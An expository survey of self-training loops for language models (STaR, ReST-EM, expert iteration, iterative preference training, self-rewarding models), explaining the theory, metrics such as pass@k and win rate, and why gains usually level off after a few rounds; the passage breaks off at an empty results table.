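# Why Repeated Self-Training of Language Models Stops Helping After a Few Rounds

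## How self-training loops work and how their progress is measured

Self-training is a way to improve a language model using its own output. The model answers a set of questions, some kind of check selects the better answers, and the model trains on those. The improved model can then answer the questions again to start another round. Researchers use self-training mostly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check whether an answer is right. They also use a modified form for general instruction-following. The method appeals to them largely because human-written solutions to hard problems are scarce and expensive.

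The procedure sets no limit on the number of rounds, but most published runs stop after a few. A round, which many papers call an iteration, is one full pass of generating, selecting and training. The first round usually brings most of the gain. Later rounds bring little, and some make the model worse. Researchers have offered several explanations, and comparing them requires knowing what happens inside a round and what the reported scores measure.

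### One round, step by step

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each possible next token, the model computes a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature. If two tokens have scores 2 and 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and 1.6 times as likely at 2. Higher temperatures therefore give more varied answers. In greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, so it gives one fixed answer per question.

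Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, adjusting its parameters so that the example answers become more probable. The calculation is the same whether a person or the model wrote those answers, so self-training can use the model's own.

Selection requires a reward, a numerical score for each answer. In most of this work, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key or if a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The verifier is whatever decides which answers to keep. An answer key, a set of unit tests or a proof checker provides outside verification. In self-judging, the model being trained rates its own answers or takes a majority vote among them.

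Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce a large family of training methods to one procedure, which is to sample questions, generate answers, label them good or bad, and fine-tune the model. They also point out that none of these methods can make progress on a question if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer to it.

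### The main variants

Expert iteration is the oldest of the loops discussed here. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed it for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A neural network, the apprentice, plays against itself to collect positions. In each position, a slow tree search, the expert, simulates thousands of continuations to find a better move than the network would pick without searching. A new network learns to imitate the search and then guides the next one. The apprentice can at best match the expert it imitates, so the gap between them limits how much it can improve in one round. For language models, a related quantity is the generation-verification gap, the rise in average quality from filtering a model's outputs before any training. Anthony and colleagues restarted the imitation step from scratch each round, and in a second version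 pooled the data from all earlier rounds.

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied expert iteration to language models that write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The model proposes steps, a search combines them, and Lean accepts or rejects the result. Each round fine-tunes the same base model on all the successful proofs found so far. Removing duplicates across rounds was important for keeping the process stable. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) builds on the same alternation of search and imitation.

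*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simpler loop, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which drops the search. The model sees a few worked examples, then uses greedy decoding to write out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. The loop keeps the attempts whose answers match the answer key. Each round of training starts from the original model to avoid overfitting (fitting the training questions too closely to do well on new ones).

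When the model makes only one greedy attempt per question, the questions it gets wrong add nothing to the training set, and improvement ends once no new ones become solvable. STaR addresses this with "rationalization", in which the model sees the correct answer to each failed question as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. If the reasoning reaches that answer, STaR adds it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had found it unaided.

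In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which draws 100 solutions per question at a temperature of 0.7 and discards those with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic. It then keeps one solution for each distinct list of equations. The pretrained model trains on these together with the human-written solutions, and the process ends after one round. Deduplication removed most of the correct solutions. One model with 7 billion parameters produced about 53 correct solutions per question, of which only about five were distinct.

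*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes ReST-EM, which repeats a similar procedure over several rounds. Each round draws 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem, applies a binary reward, keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem and fine-tunes the original model on them. ReST-EM's predecessor, ReST, instead fine-tunes the latest model. When Singh and colleagues compared the two choices on programming, scores on the training task's test set were similar, but restarting from the original model did much better on a separate coding benchmark.

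The two teams disagree about how to reach harder problems. Zelikman and colleagues rejected high-temperature sampling because it produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and Singh and colleagues rejected rationalization for the same reason. Their models and tasks differed, so both may be right about their own case. An answer key checks only the final answer, so solutions with incorrect reasoning can pass.

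None of the language-model loops so far trains the model directly against its wrong final answers. Preference training does. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, sample 30 solutions per problem and pair correct ones (w) with incorrect ones (l). They add a human-written solution to the correct set so that it is never empty. The model then trains on this loss:

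loss = −log σ( β log[p(w)/p_old(w)] − β log[p(l)/p_old(l)] ) − α log p(w) / length(w)

Here σ is the logistic function, p_old is the probability under the previous round's model, and α and β are constants. The first term is direct preference optimization (DPO), which widens the margin between the two answers relative to the previous model. DPO alone can widen the margin while both probabilities fall, and in these experiments the correct answers did become less probable. The second term counteracts that drop. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives a general reason for caution with negative examples, which is that training on good answers alone remains stable because no probability can exceed 1, so the objective has an upper bound. Each round of the Pang method starts from the latest model.

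The last variant uses the model itself, instead of an answer key, to judge responses. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the model first trains on a small set of human examples. It then writes four responses to each new prompt and scores them from 0 to 5 against a written rubric. It scores each response three times and averages the results to remove some of the noise. The best and worst responses form a pair for DPO, and training continues from the latest model. Because the same model writes and judges the responses, each round also changes the judge.

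| Method | Attempts | Verifier | Training data | Starting point each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, Hex | One tree search per position | The search | The search's move choices | New network |
| Expert iteration, Lean | Proof searches | Proof checker | Proofs from all rounds | Same base model |
| STaR | One greedy answer, a second with a hint if it fails | Answer key | Correct reasoning | Original model |
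| RFT | 100 samples | Answer key, arithmetic check | Distinct correct solutions, human solutions | Pretrained model, one round only |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 samples | Answer key or unit tests | Up to ten correct solutions per problem | Original model |
| Iterated preference training | 30 samples | Answer key | Correct–incorrect pairs | Latest model |
| Self-rewarding | Four samples | The model itself | Best–worst pairs | Latest model |

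### What the theory guarantees

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between two easy problems in order to solve a hard one. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to problem x, and r(x,y) for the reward. With a binary reward, the chance of success on the problem is

P(x) = Σ r(x,y) p(y|x), summed over all possible answers y.

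The aim is to raise log P(x), but nobody can sum over every possible answer. Instead, take any other distribution q over answers. Jensen's inequality then gives a lower bound:

log P(x) ≥ Σ q(y|x) log[ r(x,y) p(y|x) / q(y|x) ]

The expectation step holds the model fixed and looks for the q that makes the bound as high as possible. The solution is

q(y|x) = r(x,y) p(y|x) / P(x),

so the new target is proportional to the reward times the current model's probability. Suppose the model solves a problem by method A 15% of the time and by method B 5% of the time, and fails otherwise. The target then gives A 75% and B 25%. Wrong answers vanish and the right ones keep their proportions. Sampling from the model and throwing away the failures draws from exactly this distribution, with no need to calculate it.

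The maximization step holds q fixed and changes the model to raise the bound. It does this by maximizing Σ q(y|x) log p(y|x), which is ordinary fine-tuning on the surviving answers. Neither step can lower the bound, and the bound equals log P(x) after the expectation step, so the average of log P(x) over the training problems cannot fall from one round to the next.

If the model could match its target perfectly, one round would put all its probability on correct answers to every training problem it had any chance of solving, and a second round would change nothing. The gradual curves in published runs therefore reflect departures from this ideal case, and the derivation does not predict their shape.

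Several of those departures also break the guarantee. Real loops draw a few dozen samples per problem instead of using the full distribution. ReST-EM starts each fit from the original model and stops when reward on a validation set stops improving, so the new model can do worse on the bound than the old one. Above all, the derivation covers only training problems, and a model can improve on those without improving on test problems. Singh and colleagues found that training accuracy rose steadily with each round while test accuracy did not, and they suspected overfitting.

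Even on the training problems, the average logarithm of the model's probability of solving a problem can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the model solves two problems with probabilities 0.01 and 0.90, and training changes these to 0.05 and 0.50. The average logarithm rises because the fivefold improvement on the hard problem outweighs the loss on the easy one, but average accuracy drops from about 46% to 28%.

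How much this matters depends on how problems are weighted. The example gives every problem equal weight. If each correct sample counts once, easy problems dominate the training set, and fine-tuning maximizes a lower bound on average reward itself. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves this bound from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. The bound loosens as the new model moves away from the one that produced the samples. ReST-EM uses at most ten solutions per problem, which puts it between the two schemes.

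### Measuring progress

The most common score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Singh and colleagues and Pang and colleagues use greedy decoding to compute it for their main results, while others average over random samples, and the two methods can give different scores. For Polu and colleagues, a single attempt is an entire proof search, with up to 512 expansions and eight candidate steps at each.

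Majority voting samples many answers and submits the most common one. It needs no verifier or training, and it can raise accuracy substantially. Pang and colleagues' starting model solved 55.6% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with greedy decoding, and 70.7% with a vote among 32 samples.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. It shows what a model can reach with several tries and a perfect verifier. The obvious estimate, drawing k samples and looking for a success, is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

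pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k samples contains only failures. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5 there are 252 possible choices, of which 56 avoid both correct answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Plugging the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives only 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. The estimator has conditions of its own, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out: the samples must be independent draws from the model, and n should be reasonably large relative to k.

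The three measures can give different results for the same ten answers. If two answers are correct and five give the same wrong number, pass@1 is 20%, the majority vote is wrong, and pass@5 is 78%. Training that makes common answers more common can therefore raise one score and lower another.

Pass@k also has a close link to the training objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands the logarithm of a success probability p as

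log p = −[ (1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + … ]

Each (1−p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail, which equals 1 − pass@k. Raising log p therefore improves a weighted mix of pass@k over all k, whereas standard reinforcement learning on average reward targets only pass@1. In practice, with N samples per problem, the terms beyond k = N drop out, and a problem with no successful samples doesn't affect the update.

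The best temperature for pass@k depends on k. For one model, Chen and colleagues found 0.2 best for pass@1 and 0.8 best for pass@100. A difference in pass@k between rounds at a single temperature can therefore reflect how well that temperature suits each model as well as any change in ability. The question format also matters, because blind guessing on five-way multiple choice achieves a pass@5 of 67%.

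Open-ended instructions have no answer key, so researchers usually measure self-rewarding models by win rate. This is the percentage of prompts on which a judge, often another language model, prefers the model's response to a fixed competitor's. Any biases the judge has will affect the win rate.

### Saturation, reversal and model collapse

Saturation means that the gain per round shrinks to about zero. For example, in four rounds of training by Pang and colleagues, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and finally 81.6%, with gains of 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. Having fewer unsolved problems left doesn't fully explain the slowdown, because the share of remaining errors removed also fell, from 39% in the first round to under 3% in the fourth. The last gain is too small to interpret by itself, since a score near 81% on the 1,319 test problems has a standard error of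 about one point. The rounds also differed in sampling temperature, which the team raised from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two, hoping to collect enough wrong answers to form pairs.

Reversal means that a further round lowers the measured score, or lowers some other ability while the main score rises. Test performance dropped in ReST-EM's second round on programming problems, for example. A decline in another ability is easy to miss because it appears only if someone tests that ability. Reporting habits can also hide reversals. Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR until performance levelled off and reported the best results, which is a sensible way to build a good model but doesn't show what another round would have done.

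Model collapse is different from the other two, although discussions of training on synthetic data often confuse them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines it as a degenerative process in which each generation of models trains on the previous one's output and gradually loses the original data distribution. Rare content disappears first, and later the outputs narrow until they bear little resemblance to the original data. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. Predictions of real text got worse over the generations, though only slightly when 10% of the original data stayed in the mix.

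Self-training differs from the model collapse experiment of Shumailov and colleagues mainly in selection. They trained on everything the models produced, so errors passed from one generation to the next, whereas self-training selects outputs with an answer key, which brings in outside information every round. Their experiment also began each generation from a pretrained model, so restarting from a fixed model does not distinguish the two. Collapse is also measured differently, by how faithfully a model reproduces a whole distribution of text. A model could lose much of that variety while its pass@1 on mathematics goes up.

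Finite sampling, one cause of collapse, also affects filtered loops. Shumailov and colleagues identify it as the primary source of error, because an event too rare to appear in the sample is missing from the next training set. A filter removes wrong answers, but it cannot add correct ones that the model never sampled. If a model uses some valid method in 1% of its attempts at a problem, 32 samples will miss it about 72% of the time.

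## Results round by round when answers are checked from outside

An answer key or a proof checker applies the same standard in every round, so outside verification makes it easier to see what repetition does to a model. If gains shrink under these conditions, a change in the grading standard cannot be the reason. The runs from 2022 to 2024 used models that are weak by current standards, but those runs established the methods and produced the claims that later work has tested. Runs from 2025 and 2026 show how much of the pattern carries over to stronger models.

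### Early runs with many rounds

Zelikman and colleagues built STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Their simplest task was to add two numbers of up to five digits while writing out each carry. Given only worked examples, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with answer hints (rationalization) raised that to 32%. After 16 rounds, accuracy across all lengths was 89.5%. A copy of GPT-J trained on 10,000 examples to give only the sum, without working, reached 76.3%.

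Without the hints, progress came in stages. The model did badly on sums of a given length until it was good at the next shorter length, so a later round could bring a larger gain than an earlier one. In another experiment, the team added longer numbers around the 20th round. Accuracy on the original lengths quickly improved, and the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never trained on. Training also became less stable, for reasons the team could not identify.

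STaR's best-known result is on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. With STaR, it reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. With 1,221 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the 0.5-point gap between the two models is within the noise, though only the smaller one had learned to reason before answering. STaR's figure is also biased slightly upward because it is the best of several rounds' noisy scores.

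Keeping the worked examples in the prompt during training helped nearly as much as the hints did, raising the score from 60.9% to 68.8% without hints and from 69.9% to 72.5% with them. Random guessing gets a fifth of these questions right, so the team also checked the reasoning. Twenty crowdworkers compared explanations for questions GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to rank the explanation from after training higher.

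STaR helped much less on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% after 36 rounds, and another ten rounds with hints brought it to 10.7%, a gain smaller than the standard error. The final training set covered under 29% of the training questions, and hints had contributed only half a percentage point of that. Most of the problems were still unsolved when accuracy levelled off, so the plateau was not for lack of room to improve. A weak starting model can also prevent the loop from working at all, as happened with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition.

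Polu and colleagues saw steadier progress in formal mathematics. They ran eight rounds with a 774-million-parameter model on about 25,000 statements from mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. On held-out mathlib statements, pass@1 rose from 56.3% to 62.6% and pass@8 from 66.3% to 70.7%. The rise was close to logarithmic, with each doubling of the round index adding roughly two points of pass@1. On such a curve, the first round adds 2.0 points, the last adds 0.3, and the first three together give about 63% of the total gain. The gains shrink quickly, but the curve doesn't plateau or reverse.

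The count of eight leaves out an earlier step that was much like a round. The team had the initial model search for proofs of the training statements, then trained it on the successful searches. The model also learned to estimate the remaining length of a proof, which guided later searches. This step raised pass@1 from 46.7% to 56.3%, more than the next eight rounds combined. Because it changed the search as well as the data, the gain can't all be attributed to self-training.

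The later rounds helped more with harder, unfamiliar problems. On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the preliminary step barely changed pass@1 (28.4% to 28.5%), and the first rounds of the loop helped little. Later rounds raised it to 31.3%. It reached 33.6% when the team expanded the training pool with 5,600 computer-generated inequalities and 327 exercises they had translated into Lean by hand.

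Polu and colleagues also ran a control, which many later papers lack, that repeated the proof searches without retraining the model. The share of statements proved at least once grew more slowly in the control than in the full loop, even after adjusting for the computing power the control saved by skipping training. On the hardest of the generated inequalities, the control proved none and the full loop proved six out of 800. Over the eight rounds the number of training statements with a proof rose from 17,390 to 19,476. In the team's view, each round proves slightly harder statements, which then provide better training data for the next.

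### The two-round plateau

ReST-EM used far larger models, from Google's PaLM 2 family, and far more samples per round. Singh and colleagues trained them on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark.

The full procedure raised the accuracy of the largest model, PaLM 2-L, by 6.34 points on MATH, mostly in the first round. Accuracy was 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A score near 41% on the benchmark's 5,000 test problems has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the third round's gain is hard to distinguish from zero.

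The team then tested whether repeated rounds helped more than extra sampling alone. They drew three times as many solutions from the original model, trained it once on them, and got 40.3%. Three ordinary rounds use the same total number of samples, so repetition added about 1.6 points. The benefit is modest and comes from one training run of each kind.

On APPS, the first round brought most of the gain, and the second lowered the score. Scores on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems used to test transfer, also fell with further rounds. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting because training accuracy was still rising, and they noted that APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by running several rounds on a subset of MATH the size of APPS. Their experiment on dataset size used a single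 round, and training on 4,000 MATH questions gave a slightly worse model than training on 2,000. They attributed this to chance variation in fine-tuning, which was too expensive for them to measure. Variation of that size could also account for part of a small drop between rounds.

Apart from the reversal on APPS, the gains were broad. Pass@k rose at every k the team tested, most of all at k = 1. PaLM 2-L's score on MATH, with a majority vote over 64 samples, rose from 44.02% to 48.82%. The model improved on problems of every difficulty, especially those that the original model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Scores on GSM8K also rose, and the team found no major decline on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks.

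Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar plateau on GSM8K with two open models, Llama-2 7B and 13B. They drew 96 samples per question, removed duplicates and retrained from the pretrained model each time. When the first samples came from a model already trained on human-written solutions, accuracy rose from 41% to 48% for the smaller model and from 48% to 53% for the larger. Both reached their best score after two rounds and then stayed level.

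The plateau came later, after four or five rounds, when the loop began with a pretrained model and two worked examples. On GSM8K, the smaller model rose from 5% to 31% and the larger from 3% to 40%. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, they rose from about 5% to 58% and 69%, respectively. Much of the smaller model's gain on GSM8K took little sampling. In a simplified test, it reached 17% after one round with a single sample per question.

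Havrilla and colleagues also found that solutions became more varied during the first two rounds, when accuracy was rising fastest. After that, the number of distinct calculation sequences levelled off or fell slightly while accuracy rose slowly. They also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that updates the model continuously instead of in separate rounds. PPO reached nearly the same accuracy on GSM8K, with 32% and 41% from the pretrained start, so the halt at this level is not specific to training in rounds.

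### The claim to go beyond human data

*Beyond Human Data*, the ReST-EM paper, compares training on generated solutions with training on human-written ones. A model can generate ten solutions to a problem for which the dataset has only one. To remove that advantage, Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved and used one solution to each. Training on generated solutions still produced a better model. The researchers suggested that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. Larger models also gained slightly more on MATH than smaller ones (6.34 points against 5.94).

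The claim held up less well with weaker models. In the Llama-2 experiments, the loop without human solutions ended at 31% and 40% on GSM8K, while ordinary fine-tuning on human solutions gave 41% and 48%. Fine-tuning on human solutions first and then self-training gave the best results. The two findings are compatible because PaLM 2-L could already solve a good share of MATH, whereas the Llama-2 models began near zero and had few correct solutions of their own to learn from.

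A strong starting model can also get worse when it is trained on its own correct solutions. *EvoCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested STaR-style fine-tuning as a baseline on four newer models and averaged their scores over six mathematics benchmarks. The average rose for three models but fell from 40.3% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. That model's score on GSM8K alone fell from 88.2% to 67.9%. This was a harsh test because the training concentrated on problems the models had failed, and the test did not include human solutions for comparison.

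The results support a narrower claim, that an already competent model can learn more from its own checked solutions than from one human solution per problem. The procedure also depends on people more than the title suggests. Singh and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that someone has to collect the problems and supply a way to score the answers.

### Runs from 2025 and 2026

EvoCoT is a loop that targets the problems a model cannot solve. It collects those that the model failed in all eight attempts, shows the model the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads there. It keeps the reasoning if the model can then derive the answer from it. EvoCoT then trains the model with reinforcement learning, first supplying the whole chain of reasoning and then removing one step at a time until the model sees only the question. Liu and colleagues started from models that had already been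 through ordinary reinforcement learning and so had already made the easy gains. For Qwen2.5-7B, that earlier training had raised the average from 40.3% to 51.2%.

In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to improve correct Lean proofs. They trained separately for three goals: fewer steps, more independent sub-proofs ("modularity"), and fewer named outside lemmas ("dependencies"). Lean checks that the new proof is valid, and a program measures the improvement. They used the iterated preference training of Pang and colleagues, mixing in some data from earlier rounds. Each score is the average improvement from the best of 16 attempts at each proof.

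| Run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCoT, Qwen2.5-7B (%) | 51.2 | 52.2 | **53.5** | 52.9 | – |
| EvoCoT, R1-Qwen-1.5B (%) | 63.6 | 64.3 | **66.7** | 65.8 | – |
| EvoCoT, Llama3.1-8B (%) | 19.5 | 20.2 | **20.4** | 19.3 | – |
| ImProver 2, length | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | **0.330** | 0.299 |
| ImProver 2, modularity | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | **0.143** | 0.096 |
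| ImProver 2, dependencies | 0.056 | 0.137 | **0.206** | 0.165 | – |

All three EvoCoT runs reach their highest average score in the second round, but the declines that follow are not equally convincing. The average gives the same weight to six benchmarks of very different sizes. For Qwen2.5-7B, the third round raised the scores on GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench. The average fell because the model solved one fewer problem out of 30 on AIME 2024 and two fewer out of 40 on AMC 2023, and scored 1.8 points lower on Minerva Math. The second-round peak depends on the same small benchmarks, and the MATH score was lower at the peak than at the start. The decline is clearer for Llama3.1-8B, which lost 7.2 points on GSM8K in the third round, several times the standard error, and 3.4 points on MATH.

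Liu and colleagues looked at the problems that stayed unsolved through every round. About 10% of them, over 30 problems, had wrong answers in the answer key. In other cases, the model could not produce sound reasoning even when given the answer. It either reached a different result or stated the given answer after a calculation that didn't lead to it. This explains why a loop would stop finding new material, but not why Llama3.1-8B lost the ability to solve problems it could solve a round earlier.

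Unusually, the second round of the ImProver 2 runs improved both length and modularity more than the first. The later declines were large compared with the earlier gains. For modularity, the fourth round undid about a third of the total improvement. Ahuja and colleagues interpret this as saturation rather than instability, because the model has already learned the common ways of improving a proof and further rounds train it on narrower and noisier examples. But such saturation would explain a flat curve more naturally than a falling one.

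Training the model to use fewer dependencies in its proofs moved it from safe edits to riskier ones, a change the main scores don't show. Its selected rewrites were valid Lean proofs 75% of the time before this training, 42% after one round and 37% after three. The share of proofs that it both kept valid and improved rose from 3.7% to 9.3% after one round and 10.6% after two, then fell to 6.9% after three.

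Other recent work finds that gains shrink but performance does not fall. *OptProver* (2026), another Lean prover, improved sharply on both pass@1 and pass@32 in the first round of expert iteration, then by less in each later round. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) tested loops that repair structured workflows, using a rule set in advance that a loop would continue only if a round brought a net gain of at least four solved tasks. For one model, the first round brought a net gain of 17 tasks within the allowed attempts and the second a net gain of two, so the loop stopped, although the second round still made a material difference to single attempts. Another model's gains grew before they shrank. It went from solving 10 of 32 tasks to 13 and then 22, and its third step brought a net gain of two. A third model solved all 32 tasks after one round, so a second could not improve its score.

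Problem difficulty also affects how fast the gains shrink. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) ran two rounds of a STaR-style loop and measured how well the model could do when a verifier chose among its samples. This ceiling rose in both rounds, but the second gain was smaller than the first on an easy set of problems and about the same on a hard one. The experiment used four independent training runs, which guards against the chance variation that worried Singh and colleagues. Two rounds are too few to show how long the gains on hard problems would last.

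### Longer runs and later plateaus

Some recent loops continue to improve well past the second round. One way they differ from other loops is that their verifiers are stricter. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) compared two selection rules over five rounds on GSM8K. When the rule checked only the final answer, accuracy levelled off after round two. When it also checked the individual reasoning steps, which meant discarding about 34% of the solutions with correct answers, accuracy rose through all five rounds. A plateau at round two is therefore not inevitable on GSM8K.

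Extra rounds help more when the model trains on new problems. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), the model writes new specifications for programs, tries to write code that meets them, and trains on what a formal verifier accepts. With a total of 1,000 specifications, one round gave a pass@1 of 21.0%, and splitting the same total over five rounds gave 42.3%. One round with 4,000 specifications gave only 28.0%, so adding rounds helped far more than adding specifications. Pass@10 rose less, from 60.0% to 66.7% with 4,000 specifications. In ReST-EM's similar comparison, where every round reused the same problems, splitting the work into rounds added 1.6 points.

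The longest runs are in theorem proving, where researchers can collect very large pools of statements. *MPS-Prover* (2025) went through 26 rounds of expert iteration and accumulated over 30,000 proved theorems, but that total does not show how much the later rounds added. In *BFS-Prover* (2025), the average length of the proofs found tended to grow over the rounds, which is some evidence that late rounds can still be productive. However, proof length is an unreliable sign of difficulty when comparing systems. Polu and colleagues used a search that favored short proofs, and their average length fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0 while the number of proved statements rose.

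First-round results in this field also need careful interpretation, because the training data may come from another model. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) began with proofs that a different, already trained prover had found for a pool of 1.78 million statements. Its first round therefore transferred skill from that prover, and only the later rounds were self-training.

### How well "two or three rounds" fits

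| Run | Verifier | Rounds run | Best round | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues, GSM8K | Answer key | 36, then 10 with hints | Last | Run ended at the plateau |
| Polu and colleagues, mathlib | Lean | 8 | 8 | Run ended, gains still positive |
| Singh and colleagues, MATH | Answer key | 3 | 3 | Run ended, last gain 0.9 points |
| Singh and colleagues, APPS | Unit tests | At least 2 | 1 | Fell |
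| Havrilla and colleagues, after human solutions | Answer key | At least 2 | 2 | Level |
| Havrilla and colleagues, from pretrained model | Answer key | 5 | 4 or 5 | Level |
| Liu and colleagues, three models | Answer key | 3 | 2 | Fell, clearly for one model |
| Ahuja and colleagues, length and modularity | Lean and a metric | 4 | 3 | Fell |
| Ahuja and colleagues, dependencies | Lean and a metric | 3 | 2 | Fell |
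| *Reliable Self-Improvement Training*, answers only | Answer key | 5 | 2 | Level |
| *Reliable Self-Improvement Training*, answers and steps | Answer key and step checks | 5 | 5 | Run ended, still improving |
| *Propose, Solve, Verify* | Formal verifier | 5, compared with 1 | 5 | Run ended |

The rule of thumb that gains stop after a few rounds fits loops that reuse a fixed set of a few thousand problems, draw many samples in each round, and start from a model that already handles the task reasonably well. On programming, ReST-EM peaked sooner, with its best score after a single round. Loops that start from a very weak model, draw on a broad pool of statements, generate new problems, or apply stricter checks can keep improving for longer.

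A plateau "after two rounds" can also mean very different amounts of sampling and training, because rounds vary in size. STaR's 36 rounds on GSM8K, with one attempt per question, drew about 270,000 answers in total, while a single round by Havrilla and colleagues on the same benchmark drew about 670,000. When they cut samples per question from 96 to four, their loop needed more rounds to level off but far fewer samples overall, and it finished only a few points lower. STaR also trained for longer as the rounds went on, starting with 40 steps on GSM8K and increasing the number by 20% each round until it reached 7,912.

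Stopping rules also affect the results in the table. Ahuja and colleagues trained until the score on validation problems fell, then kept the best version. A run under that rule nearly always ends with a decline, and it cannot show whether the score would have recovered in the next round. In runs that ended while scores were still rising, the best round is simply the last one tried.

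## Results round by round when the model judges itself

Without an answer key, the model's own judgements determine what it trains on. The main attraction of this method is that the judge may improve along with the model, but it may drift or reinforce its own mistakes. Progress is also harder to measure, since most of these runs use open-ended instructions and rely on win rates.

### The first self-rewarding run

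Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Their rubric gives one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" counts three iterations, but the first is ordinary fine-tuning, so the model judged itself in only two. The researchers measured progress on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate was 9.94% before self-judging, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. The second gain was nearly as large as the first, although the second round also used more data (6,942 pairs against 3,964). The researchers also compared responses to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and preferred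 those from later rounds.

The model also became a slightly better judge. It ranked pairs of responses the same way human raters did 78.7% of the time before the self-judged rounds, 80.4% after the first and 81.7% after the second. Training on grading examples had helped far more, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Yuan and colleagues still took the small rise as a sign of a possible "virtuous circle" in which a better model gives itself better feedback, perhaps improving beyond what human preference data allows. They also expected the effect to saturate in practice, and noted that they had tried only one short run.

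The AlpacaEval win rate did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, despite gains elsewhere. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 59.3% and then 57.7%, a total drop of about twice the standard error. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They also noted that their prompts contained little reasoning.

The loop relied on two models besides the one being trained. Llama 2-Chat wrote the new prompts, and comparisons by Claude 2 determined when to stop training within each round.

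### Length and style in win rates

Over the same two rounds, the average response grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. Language models acting as judges tend to rate longer answers higher. When a model judges itself, this bias compounds, because training on the longer responses it picks makes long responses more probable, and it then picks the longest of those in the next round. If the benchmark's judge has the same bias, the win rate rises even when the answers are no more useful. Other features of style that both judges rate highly, such as headings or a confident tone, can have the same effect.

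AlpacaEval 2 therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one of the inputs. The correction covers only length, so other effects of style remain.

The two measures can give opposite results for the same run. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the self-rewarding procedure on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

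| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
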